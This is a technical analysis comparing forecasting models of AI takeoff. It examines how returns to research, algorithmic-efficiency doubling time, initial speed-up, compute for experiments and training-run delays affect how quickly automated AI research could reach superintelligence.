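Progress accelerates if k is greater than beta, so k/beta is equivalent to r. Each doubling of U takes 2^(beta/k − 1) times as long as the one before. A 20% increase in the time per doubling corresponds to an r of about 0.8, and AI 2027's 30% decrease corresponds to about 2.1. The new model moved the central case from well above the threshold of 1 to slightly below it.

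A faster efficiency rate would lower both beta and k, with partly offsetting effects on r. Beta would fall, as in the basic equation, because the same research effort produced faster progress. The value of k would fall because effective compute grew more during each year of improvement in AI's taste, so each doubling must have improved taste by less. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, cutting D from 8 months to 4.5 would raise r by 78% if only beta changed, but by about 35% if k changed as well.

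#### Growing compute shortens the slow takeoffs

The forecast takeoff is much shorter than the decades that an r of 0.8 might suggest. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits automation of chip design and production and a possible shift to research that needs less compute.

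Kokotajlo and Lifland note that their new model gives less weight than AI 2027 to both very fast and very slow takeoffs, largely because it lets the compute supply grow.

Adding compute growth to the basic equation shows roughly how large this effect is. The table keeps D at 4.5 months and lambda at 1. In the last column, the compute available for AI researchers grows 4.5-fold a year, and the number of researchers grows with it.

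| Returns r | 20 doublings, compute fixed | 20 doublings, compute growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67 years | 37 months |
| 1 | 7.5 years | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 35 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 13 months | 8 months |

The longest takeoff is about 60 times as long as the shortest when compute is fixed, but less than five times as long when compute grows. When r is below 1, extra chips provide the additional researchers that software improvements do not.

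D also has less effect on takeoff length. With r at 1.2, raising D from 2 to 13 months lengthens the growing-compute takeoff from about 9 months to 21, a factor of 2.4 instead of 6.5.

These numbers depend on very fast growth in compute. In the top row, the company's compute grows about 100-fold in three years, and experiments never become a bottleneck. If compute grew more slowly, the results would be closer to those in the middle column.

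### Arrival date and takeoff length

Changing an input can affect when full automation arrives, how long takeoff lasts, or both. One of the changes to the Open Philanthropy model moves the two in opposite directions.

| Change in the Full Takeoff Model | Full automation arrives | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|---|
| Median training requirement lowered from 10^36 to 10^31 operations | 2034 instead of 2043 | 1.7 years instead of 2.9 |
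| Returns raised from 1.25 to 2.5 | About 3 years sooner | Shorter |
| Wider gap between 20% and 100%, same training requirement | Sooner | Longer |

A wider gap has this double effect because AI that can do a fifth of the work appears earlier. It then has more time to speed up research, but it also has to improve more before it can do all the work. A wide gap is therefore a reason to expect full automation sooner but a longer takeoff.

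A shorter doubling time of algorithmic efficiency (D) brings the first milestone forward and shortens the gap between the two, but by different proportions. Suppose that full automation requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and humans do all the research until then. Cutting D from 8 months to 4.5 reduces the time to full automation by about a quarter, from 33 months to 25. Takeoff with fixed compute shortens by 44%, because its length is proportional to D.

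Measured in months, though, the arrival date of full automation can change more than the length of the takeoff. With the lambda and beta that Chan and colleagues use and an eightfold initial speed-up, faster efficiency improvement shortens the 20-doubling takeoff from 4.2 months to 2.4. It brings full automation forward by eight months.

Those eight months assume that the 1,000-fold requirement stays the same. If a modeller derives the requirement from benchmark trends, it should change with D. For example, if time horizons double every four months and automated coding is ten doublings away, it will arrive in 40 months at recent growth rates, whatever D is. A shorter D means effective compute has been growing faster, but also that each doubling of the horizon has required a larger increase in it. D would then affect the date only if the trend changed, for example because compute grew more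 slowly or AI sped up research.

Other assumptions about time horizons can move the date of the automated coder by years. Kokotajlo's settings assume that time horizons double faster and faster. Replacing that assumption with a constant doubling time delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. A constant doubling time of about four months, which seems to match the recent trend, gives 2030. These tests concern the stage before automated coding, so they are of little use for estimating how long the rest of takeoff lasts.

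The forecast date of a superhuman coder and the speed of takeoff also changed for different reasons between AI 2027 and the new model. With median inputs, the date of a superhuman coder (a more demanding version of the automated coder) moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute two of those years to smaller gains from AI before that point. The old timelines model had implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth rate forever. They attribute about a year each to revised parameters, to slower growth in compute and staff, and to counting compute for experiments as an input. Takeoff became slower mainly because the new model treats research taste differently.

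Some inputs that make a superhuman coder arrive sooner also make takeoff faster. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more than AI 2027's median case, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure the overall pattern is right, because if full automation comes later, companies will have far more compute, which could make the takeoff that follows extremely fast.

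### Why rankings from different models don't match up

The result of a one-at-a-time test depends both on how sensitive the output is to an input and on how far the modeller moves that input. Davidson varies the gap in effective compute from 10-fold to 100 million-fold, but varies the returns only from 0.8 to 5, a factor of about six. The gap would probably rank above the returns even if takeoff were much less sensitive to a tenfold change in the gap than to a tenfold change in the returns.

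The gap deserves a high rank if the evidence really does leave it that uncertain. But results are hard to compare across models when one modeller uses a range that probably contains the truth and another uses the most extreme values they can imagine. In *GATE*, for instance, the range for how quickly software ideas get harder to find spans about a factor of ten. With lambda fixed, that implies a tenfold range in the returns, compared with Davidson's sixfold range, so a larger effect in *GATE* could come from the wider range alone.

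A fair comparison would use low and high values that are equally unlikely given the evidence, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of each input. It would also use the same output for both models. Davidson's ranking stops at full automation, while the AI Futures Model measures takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence.

The same new measurement would also change the models differently. In *GATE*, Epoch AI picks the constant for the starting pace so that it matches the assumed growth rate, so doubling that rate would double the constant and leave the returns unchanged. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's method would double the returns instead. A sensitivity table could list both changes as "faster algorithmic progress", although the first changes only the starting speed and the second also changes whether progress accelerates.

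Even a fair test of each input on its own would miss the effect of changing several at once. In Davidson's scenarios with the 10^36 training requirement, setting all the other inputs to their conservative values gives a takeoff of 27 years, and setting them all to their aggressive values gives 0.4 years. When he drew the inputs at random, with correlations between some of them, the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The narrower range is more informative because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

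## Which input explains most of the spread when all are uncertain?

Two recent simulations draw inputs at random but treat the efficiency rate differently. Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed in Forethought's simulation, so it contributes nothing to the spread. In Tadepalli's simulation, it matters almost twice as much as all the other inputs together. Neither simulation reports takeoff length in months. In a rough calculation for that output, the doubling time D accounts for about 10% of the variance if r is drawn separately and about 60% if r is calculated from D.

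### A simulation with a fixed efficiency rate

Forethought's simulation starts on the day of full automation, holds compute fixed, and repeats four steps:

1. Double the software level.
2. Move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits.

Here p is lambda multiplied by labour's share of research input. The first doubling time is 3 months divided by the initial speed-up, f. With the median inputs, r falls from 1.2 to 1 when software is a sixth of the way to its limits, and progress slows after that.

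Davidson and Houlden draw four inputs at random:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, f | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to software limits, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They sample the distance uniformly across its range and the other three inputs uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. They considered sampling beta, the more basic quantity, but chose r because their evidence measures r. When r is sampled, a high value of p implies a high beta as well, which keeps the ratio consistent with the data.

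At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years do in 18%. Forethought rounds these to 60% and 20%, and advises readers to trust one significant figure at most. The shares fall to 41% and 12% when the same progress has to fit into four months. The results barely change in a version where AI companies must spend some of their software gains on shortening training runs.

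#### Does a 3-month doubling time fit tenfold growth?

The 3-month figure seems to conflict with Davidson and Houlden's assumptions that effective compute has recently grown about 10x a year and that software provided half of all AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, half of 10x is about 3.2x a year, a doubling time of 7.2 months. A 3-month doubling time is 16x a year, more than the growth they attribute to software and compute combined.

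Most of the gap comes from a difference in units. Better training also makes models more capable, so Davidson and Houlden count each 6-month doubling of training efficiency as two doublings. A small mismatch remains because 6 months is still shorter than 7.2. If software provides half of all progress and doubles every 6 months, effective compute grows 16x a year. That is four doublings a year, the rate a footnote uses to convert the distance to software limits. Starting from 10x a year instead would lengthen the 3-month doubling time to 3.6 months and make every simulated explosion take 20% longer in calendar time.

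#### What drives the results

Forethought published no variance breakdown, but the three-year result is simple enough to approximate. Three years of AI progress means six years of software progress, or 24 doublings in the simulation's units. If p stays at 0.3 and r stays constant, each value of r has a smallest initial speed-up that produces 24 doublings in the first year.

| r | Smallest f that works | Share of f draws above it |
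|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 11.6 | 37% |
| 1 | 6 | 60% |
| 1.2 | 4.1 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 95% |
| 3 | Below 2 | 100% |

Averaging over the whole range of r gives 59%, close to the published 57%. The match is partly luck, because the shortcut ignores both the software limits, which would lower the share, and the years after the first, which could be faster. In this version, r has a first-order Sobol index of about 0.6 and the initial speed-up has one of about 0.1. The rest of the variance comes from their interaction.

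Drawing D at random too would hardly have changed this. With D at 1.5 or 6 months instead of 3, the average share stays between 57% and 59%. Measuring the output in years of progress cancels most of D's effect. The rest tends to average out, because a shorter D means more doublings in each year of progress, which helps when r is above 1 and hurts when it is below. Holding D fixed doesn't work for the ten-year result, which depends heavily on the software limits.

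Some of the simulation's uncertainty about r comes from disagreement about how fast efficiency grew. To reach their median r, Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for computer vision, double it to 2.8 for better capabilities, raise it to 4 for gains after pre-training, and lower it to 3 for fixed compute. They then multiply by 9/16, the ratio of the two doubling times for image recognition, to get 1.7. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns should worsen before full automation arrives, which gives 1.2. Without the 9/16, the same steps would give a median of about 2.1.

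### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli does the reverse, drawing the efficiency rate at random and calculating the returns from it. He also models a period in which AI can do only some research tasks, so an explosion depends on progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

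If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks ever more cheaply, but research still waits for the tasks that need humans. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks, with no increase in the total supply of AI labour. The slower kind of progress eventually sets the pace, so a software intelligence explosion requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

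efficiency returns = efficiency growth / research input growth

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − sigma) × research input growth)

Sigma measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If sigma is high, a few tasks that only humans can do slow research less, and the capability condition is easier to meet.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate the shrinking share of work that only humans can do. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how much of the work is in tasks longer than any given length. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He counts only the 46% of the horizon's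 growth that he attributes to software, because a software-driven explosion gets no extra compute.

The curve is fitted to only 15 tasks. METR has measured human completion times for 96 of the relevant tasks, but the fit uses only those that take longer than four hours. Starting the fit at one hour would lower the tail index, which sets how fast the human-only share shrinks, from 1.31 to 0.52.

With central inputs, the capability returns are 3.45 and the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability returns are well above the threshold, but a 6% cut in efficiency returns would prevent an explosion.

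### The results of 200,000 draws

Tadepalli draws the six inputs 200,000 times, independently of one another. The table gives the growth rates in log points per year.

| Input | Central value | Range | First-order Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Research input growth | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
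| Substitution between tasks, sigma | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. The efficiency condition alone fails in 37%, the capability condition alone fails in 7%, and both fail in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and most of that evidence describes the past. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the bottleneck. Its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

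The Sobol indices describe a yes-or-no outcome, whether a draw produces an explosion. Since 49% of draws do, the variance of that outcome is 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25. Learning the efficiency rate would remove 45% of that variance on average, leaving about 0.14, which is roughly the uncertainty of a forecaster who is 84% sure of the answer. Learning the other five inputs but not the efficiency rate would remove 24%, leaving a forecaster about 75% sure. The share of draws that produce an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

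The 0.45 and 0.24 add up to 0.69. The remaining 0.31 is uncertainty that disappears only when a forecaster knows both the efficiency rate and the other inputs. If a forecaster learns only that efficiency grows at 0.9, the efficiency condition holds when research input grows more slowly than that. This happens in 58% of draws, so the forecaster can predict the result little better than chance. Learning only that research input grows at 0.86 helps no more, since efficiency grows faster than that in 57% of draws. Knowing both rates would settle whether the condition holds.

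#### Why the efficiency rate dominates

Efficiency growth accounts for about 85% of the variance in the log of the efficiency returns. The returns are the ratio of efficiency growth to research input growth, so their log is the difference between the logs of the two, and the variances of those logs add. Tadepalli gives log efficiency growth a standard deviation of 0.40, or a variance of 0.16. He draws research input growth evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.64 to 1.15, a log width of 0.586. The variance of an even distribution is its width squared divided by 12, which is 0.029 here, so efficiency growth's share of the total is 0.16/0.189.

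The Sobol index is only 0.45 because the yes-or-no outcome also depends on capability, and cases near the threshold depend on both growth rates at once. But as the 85% indicates, the result comes mainly from efficiency growth, because its range is much wider than the range for research input and the central estimate of their ratio is almost exactly at the threshold.

### Would a different pool of rates change the result?

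Tadepalli bases the efficiency rate on four estimates. He gives half the weight to the inference-price study (1.17 log points a year), because inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run. He gives one sixth each to the text-prediction study (0.99), the computer-vision study (0.92) and the scale-independent gains from the retraining study (0.09).

He gets the standard deviation of 0.40 by averaging the errors of the individual sources. This leaves out disagreement between them, so four sources with the same errors would produce the same spread whether their central estimates were identical or tenfold apart. On a logarithmic scale, the central estimates have a variance of about 0.87, more than five times the variance in the simulation. Including this disagreement would raise the efficiency rate's share of the variance in log efficiency returns from 85% to about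 97%.

Nearly all of the disagreement among the four rates comes from the lowest one, 0.09. Differences among the other three add only about 0.01. A rate of 0.09 is much too low for a company with a lot of compute, and removing it changes the central rate more than the spread.

The next table shows how often the efficiency condition alone would hold with other pools. The first three rows average the errors the same way as the original, and the last two keep the original standard deviation.

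| Basis for the efficiency rate | Central rate | D in months | Efficiency returns | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 9.0 | 1.07 | 56% |
| Equal weights on all four | 0.79 | 10.5 | 0.92 | 42% |
| Scale-independent gains removed | 1.08 | 7.7 | 1.26 | 69% |
| Benchmark study's estimate | 1.77 | 4.7 | 2.06 | 95% |
| Forethought's fixed-compute estimate | 0.64 | 13.0 | 0.74 | 25% |

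The choice between the first two rows is a matter of judgement. The price study measures the right kind of efficiency, but over a short period and with few models. Tadepalli acknowledges these weaknesses and uses the other three estimates to compensate for them.

Leaving out the fastest estimates, from the benchmark study and MIRI (2.77 to 4.09), matters more. If the central rate were 1.77 and nothing else changed, an explosion would occur in roughly 80% of draws, and the Sobol index of the efficiency rate would fall from 0.45 to about 0.1. Most of the remaining uncertainty would then concern capability, because even a fairly low draw of the efficiency rate would exceed the threshold. These figures are approximate, but the same method reproduces the original pool's 0.45.

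With a slower central rate of 0.64, the index stays at about 0.5 because efficiency remains the bottleneck. The efficiency rate is therefore most worth measuring if it is near or below the growth rate of research input. If efficiency is clearly growing faster than research input, measuring it more precisely would do little to settle whether an explosion occurs.

Drawing the inputs independently causes a smaller problem. Tadepalli takes software's 46% share of time-horizon growth from the time-horizon study, where the calculation assumes that efficiency grows at 1.27 log points a year. His efficiency condition uses 0.92. Using 0.92 in that calculation too would lower software's share to 38% and the capability returns from 3.45 to about 2.9. A draw with fast efficiency growth should therefore also have a high software share, which would make both conditions easier to meet. Linking the two would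 probably raise the efficiency rate's index, but not by much, since the capability condition seldom prevents an explosion.

The model also leaves out some things, including compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. We therefore can't tell from his indices whether compute for experiments matters more than the efficiency rate. The model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as an efficiency gain on that task. Because the model always leaves some tasks for humans, he considers it unsuitable for the period after full automation, which is the period that takeoff length measures.

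### From whether to how long

A yes-or-no outcome also leaves out most of what people want to know about takeoff. Tadepalli counts a draw as an explosion if growth would keep accelerating, however weakly, as the technology improved without limit. In the basic equation with full automation, a D of 9 months, a lambda of 1 and no initial speed-up, 20 doublings take about 14 years if r is 1.01 and about 16 years if r is 0.99. Of these two, only the 14-year takeoff counts as an explosion, which puts it in the same category as the two-and-a-half-year takeoff that an r of 2 would produce.

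Takeoff length is easy to break down on a logarithmic scale. It equals D divided by f, times a multiplier M that depends on r, so

ln T = ln D − ln f + ln M

If the modeller draws D, f and r independently, the variances of the three terms add. The calculation below covers 20 doublings, with D from 2 to 13 months, f from 2 to 32 and p fixed at 0.3. It draws each input evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the last column, r is the doubling time of research input divided by D, with research input growing at 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year.

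| Share of variance in log takeoff length | r drawn from 0.4 to 3.6 | r drawn from 1.07 to 3.21 | r calculated from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, D | 10% | 29% | About 60% |
| Returns to research, r | 68% | 7% | Follows from D and research input |
| Research input growth | Not used | Not used | Under 5% |
| Initial speed-up, f | 22% | 64% | About 35% |

With Forethought's range for returns (r), r accounts for almost seven times as much variance as D. Most of r's contribution comes from values well below 1, where takeoffs become extremely long. The middle column uses Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models, which stays above the threshold. D then accounts for about four times as much variance as r, although D's range hasn't changed.

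D accounts for the largest share of the spread in the third column because a slower rate both lengthens the first doubling and worsens the returns. This column applies only if the uncertainty in D is about how much progress a known research effort produced. A larger p would increase r's share in the first two columns and D's share in the third.

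## Can other assumptions matter more than either?

Some other assumptions can matter more. Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, f, is more than twice as wide as the working range for the doubling time, D, and the two affect takeoff length in the same way. A shortage of compute for experiments could stop progress from accelerating even if r looks high. If every generation of models needs a training run of a few months, takeoff could last more than a year even with a very short D. The distance to the limits of software matters least of these four assumptions, unless superintelligence lies close to those limits.

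### How large is the initial speed-up?

Takeoff length in the basic equation is proportional to D divided by f, so doubling f shortens takeoff as much as halving D. Forethought's range for f is 2 to 32. With the lambda and beta that Chan and colleagues use and a D of 4.5 months, 20 doublings take about nine and a half months if f is 2 and 18 days if f is 32. Takeoff length varies less if f stays at 8 and D ranges from 2 to 13 months, going from about one month to seven.

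Chan and colleagues' projection in effect sets f to 1. Using Forethought's median of 8 instead would change the result more than switching between any two doubling times in the working range.

The size of the jump depends on how much AI labour a company has on the day of full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each as capable as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden then estimate the effect on software progress in several ways.

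| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total effect | 10x |
| The same researchers estimate each source of speed-up separately | 28x |
| Researchers estimate how much a lack of compute would slow them down | 21x |
| AI 2027's analysis of specific gains | 5x for a superhuman coder, 417x for a superhuman researcher |
| Simple economic model | 15x |

The 15x comes from the basic equation, with lambda at 0.6 and labour's share of research input at one half. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate work and compete for compute. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking causes no duplication.

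Most of these figures are above the median of 8. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious value because weaker AI systems will already have sped up research and used up some of the easy improvements. None of the methods measures an actual speed-up, and the five researchers' direct answers ranged from 2x to 20x for AI progress as a whole. With evidence this weak, a 16-fold range seems about right.

The values of f and D are also linked, because Forethought defines f relative to the pace of progress in 2020–2024, and AI now does a good deal of the research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did 26% of the company's research work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. If f is 8 relative to the older pace and AI has already doubled that pace, D has halved and only a fourfold speedup remains. A modeller who shortens D to match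 recent progress but keeps f at 8 counts AI's existing contribution twice.

The speed-up, f, and r both depend on labour's share of research input. If that share is a third instead of a half, the calculation behind the 15x gives about 6x, and Forethought's r falls from 1.2 to 0.8. With a D of 4.5 months, together these changes lengthen a 20-doubling takeoff from about 4 months to 21. Forethought's simulation draws f and r independently, so it produces too few cases in which both are low or both are high.

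### How far can software improve?

Forethought's estimate of how far software can improve starts with a comparison between AI training and human learning. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10^28 operations. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 over a lifetime of learning, so matching it would be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. They widen this to between 100-fold and a million-fold because both numbers are so uncertain.

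Davidson and Houlden then list reasons why AI could learn more efficiently than people do. The brain gets very little data for its size, and an AI without that limit might be 10x to 100,000x more efficient. Better teaching material might add a gain of 3x to 300x, and escaping the brain's physical constraints another 3x to 100x. With four smaller items included, the combined gain is 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 factors of ten in case some items overlap. Adding the two stages gives 6 to 16 factors of ten.

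For comparison, the largest past gain they found was about a hundredfold over three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would continue past a tenfold gain.

The next table applies Forethought's rule that r declines steadily to zero at the limit. It uses a D of 4.5 months, an f of 8, an initial r of 1.2, and Forethought's middle value for the effect of parallel labour.

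| Distance to the limit | First 10 doublings | All 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 factors of ten | 5.5 months | 11 years |
| 11 factors of ten | 5.1 months | 12 months |
| 16 factors of ten | 5.0 months | 10 months |
| No limit | 4.8 months | 8 months |

The first ten doublings take about five months in every row, because r has not yet fallen far. Moving the limit from 11 factors of ten to 16 also makes little difference to the time all 20 doublings take. They take 11 years in the top row because 20 doublings is almost exactly six factors of ten, which puts superintelligence right at the limit. The first 18 doublings in that row take only two years, and the last two take nine.

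The limit has a much larger effect on how far progress goes. If Erdil and Barnett are right, software would stop improving after three or four doublings. A takeoff that needed 20 would never finish, and D would affect only how soon progress stopped.

Progress could also stall before software reaches any limit on efficiency. Ord lists several limits it could reach first, such as a shortage of training data on subjects people rarely write down. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. AI companies can get around the data shortage in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a model's attempts, but it is unclear how well the same approach works elsewhere. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current designs good at work that no program can score. Cunningham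 and colleagues model a related possibility, in which AI improves at AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other economically valuable tasks. In either case, 20 doublings of efficiency might not produce superintelligence.

### Compute for experiments

The more easily labour can replace compute, the less a fixed supply of chips would hold back automated researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

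The two conflicting results from Whitfill and Wu are estimates of this elasticity. They are based on 27 observations of headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, each covering one company in one year. The estimate is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) if research needs compute in general, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) if it needs experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

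The same data produce different results because model size grew quickly. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. But the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could do little without such experiments.

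#### What each estimate implies

With compute fixed, Whitfill and Wu's model gives a different condition for acceleration in each case:

| Elasticity | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | lambda is greater than beta, so r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | lambda times labour's share is greater than beta |
| Below 1 | beta is negative, so each improvement makes the next one easier |

At an elasticity of 2.58, D and r work as they do in the basic equation. When the elasticity is near zero, extra labour adds almost nothing, so r no longer determines whether progress accelerates. Under the condition in the last row, even a constant staff of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

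In that case, the length of a takeoff is still proportional to D, but it is long for every plausible D. If beta is 0.25, Forethought's middle value, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Twenty doublings then take 27 years if D is 2 months and 177 years if D is 13 months. With the higher beta that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and 20 doublings would take hundreds of thousands of years.

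An elasticity between zero and 1 limits how large the initial speed-up can be. If labour and compute start with equal weight and lambda is 1, even an unlimited number of researchers can speed up progress by at most 2^(s/(1 − s)), where s is the elasticity. The maximum is twofold if s is 0.5, 16-fold if s is 0.8, and about 500-fold if s is 0.9. An elasticity slightly below 1 would eventually stop the acceleration but could allow a very large jump first, so the first year of a takeoff depends more on whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 0.9 than on whether it is 0.9 or 1.1.

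#### How much to trust them

The second estimate depends on each company's research compute, but Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed it, and doing so moved it from 2.58 to about zero.

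The usual reply to the compute objection, that researchers can learn from small experiments, works only if they keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that if this ratio stays fixed, the company gets a one-time increase in experiments and the number then stops growing. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly keep improving extrapolation, though they call for more data to settle the question.

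Davidson and Houlden reply differently, pointing out that software has kept improving even though companies can't run more frontier-scale experiments than before. Their compute has grown, but the frontier has grown just as fast. This counts against an elasticity of exactly zero, since in that case years of hiring should have achieved very little. But some of the software progress may have depended on ever bigger hardware.

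AI researchers' guesses are more optimistic than either Forethought's assumption or the second estimate. In interviews for AI 2027, they thought that having a tenth as much compute would slow their progress by 40%. If that relationship held at every scale, compute would have a weight of only about 0.22 in research, compared with the 0.5 that Forethought assumes. But Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* argues that models that leave out compute altogether overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute those experiments need.

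Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in models where acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. Suppose that a doubling of AI quality adds only 0.7 doublings of useful research input, because compute is scarce, and that a doubling of research input adds 1.2 doublings of AI quality. The product is 0.84, which is below the threshold of 1, so the loop can't sustain acceleration even though the second elasticity is above 1. By their rough calculation, today's loops are below the threshold but getting stronger.

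Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, point out that estimating the returns properly requires data on how companies divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Such figures could replace both the one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data and Forethought's guess about labour's share.

### Training runs

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who found no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow a takeoff. A delay that doesn't depend on D makes D matter less. With Chan and colleagues' lambda and beta and no initial speed-up, 20 doublings take between 8.4 and 54.6 months depending on D, a 6.5-fold range. Adding six months to every case, enough for two three-month training runs, makes this 14.4 to 60.6 months, a 4.2-fold range. With an eightfold initial speed-up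 as well, the range is 1.8-fold.

But a company would probably face such a delay with every new generation of models. Ord calls the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once the "generation time" and argues that modellers have neglected it. It differs from the doubling time. If a generation takes six months and makes software 16 times more efficient, the doubling time is only a month and a half, but the company still waits six months before the new model can help with research.

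The next table assumes that a generation takes at least three months and brings at most four doublings, or a 16-fold gain. The four-doubling limit is only an illustration.

| Doubling time D | No delay | One six-month delay | Three-month minimum per generation | Three-month minimum, f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.4 months | 14.4 months | 17.6 months | 15 months |
| 4.5 months | 18.9 months | 24.9 months | 25.8 months | 15 months |
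| 8 months | 33.6 months | 39.6 months | 38.9 months | 15 months |
| 13 months | 54.6 months | 60.6 months | 58.7 months | 16.5 months |

In the last column, D hardly matters, because the research finishes before the training run in almost every generation. Takeoff length then depends mainly on how much each generation improves. Takeoff could last six months if each generation brought ten doublings, because two generations would be enough, but it would last at least 30 months if each brought two.

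AI companies can shorten the wait by continuing to improve an existing model after pre-training, or by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. Cutting a three-month run to 11 days means halving it three times, which would use up only three of the 20 doublings in training efficiency. This helps explain why Forethought's results barely changed when the simulation included retraining.

Ord nonetheless expects generation time to reach a minimum. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around itself, but each affects a small part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements. Designing a better pre-training process takes months, and developing new chip-making equipment takes decades. If generation time stops falling and each generation brings the same percentage gain, the growth rate stops rising and progress becomes steadily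 exponential. That growth could still be very fast, since a 16-fold gain every three months is a doubling about every 23 days. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

Delays also make a short D harder to interpret. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model with an explicit delay and finds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. More money or staff can speed up progress without strengthening the loop.

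### Work that has to happen in order

Some research steps can't start until earlier ones finish, no matter how many researchers are added. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more chips let a company run more AI experiments at once, but each experiment still includes computations that must run in sequence.

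Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a company can use at one time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen but take longer, or progress may settle at a faster but steady rate.

A simple way to add this to the basic equation is to let the limit double m times for each doubling of software. Once the limit binds, this multiplies r by m. With a lambda of 1, an r of 1.39 and a D of 4.5 months, 20 doublings take 25 months if m is 1 or more. If the limit binds from the first day, they take 56 months with an m of 0.8, and 90 months with an m of 0.72, where progress no longer accelerates. So m could matter as much as D, and nobody has measured it.

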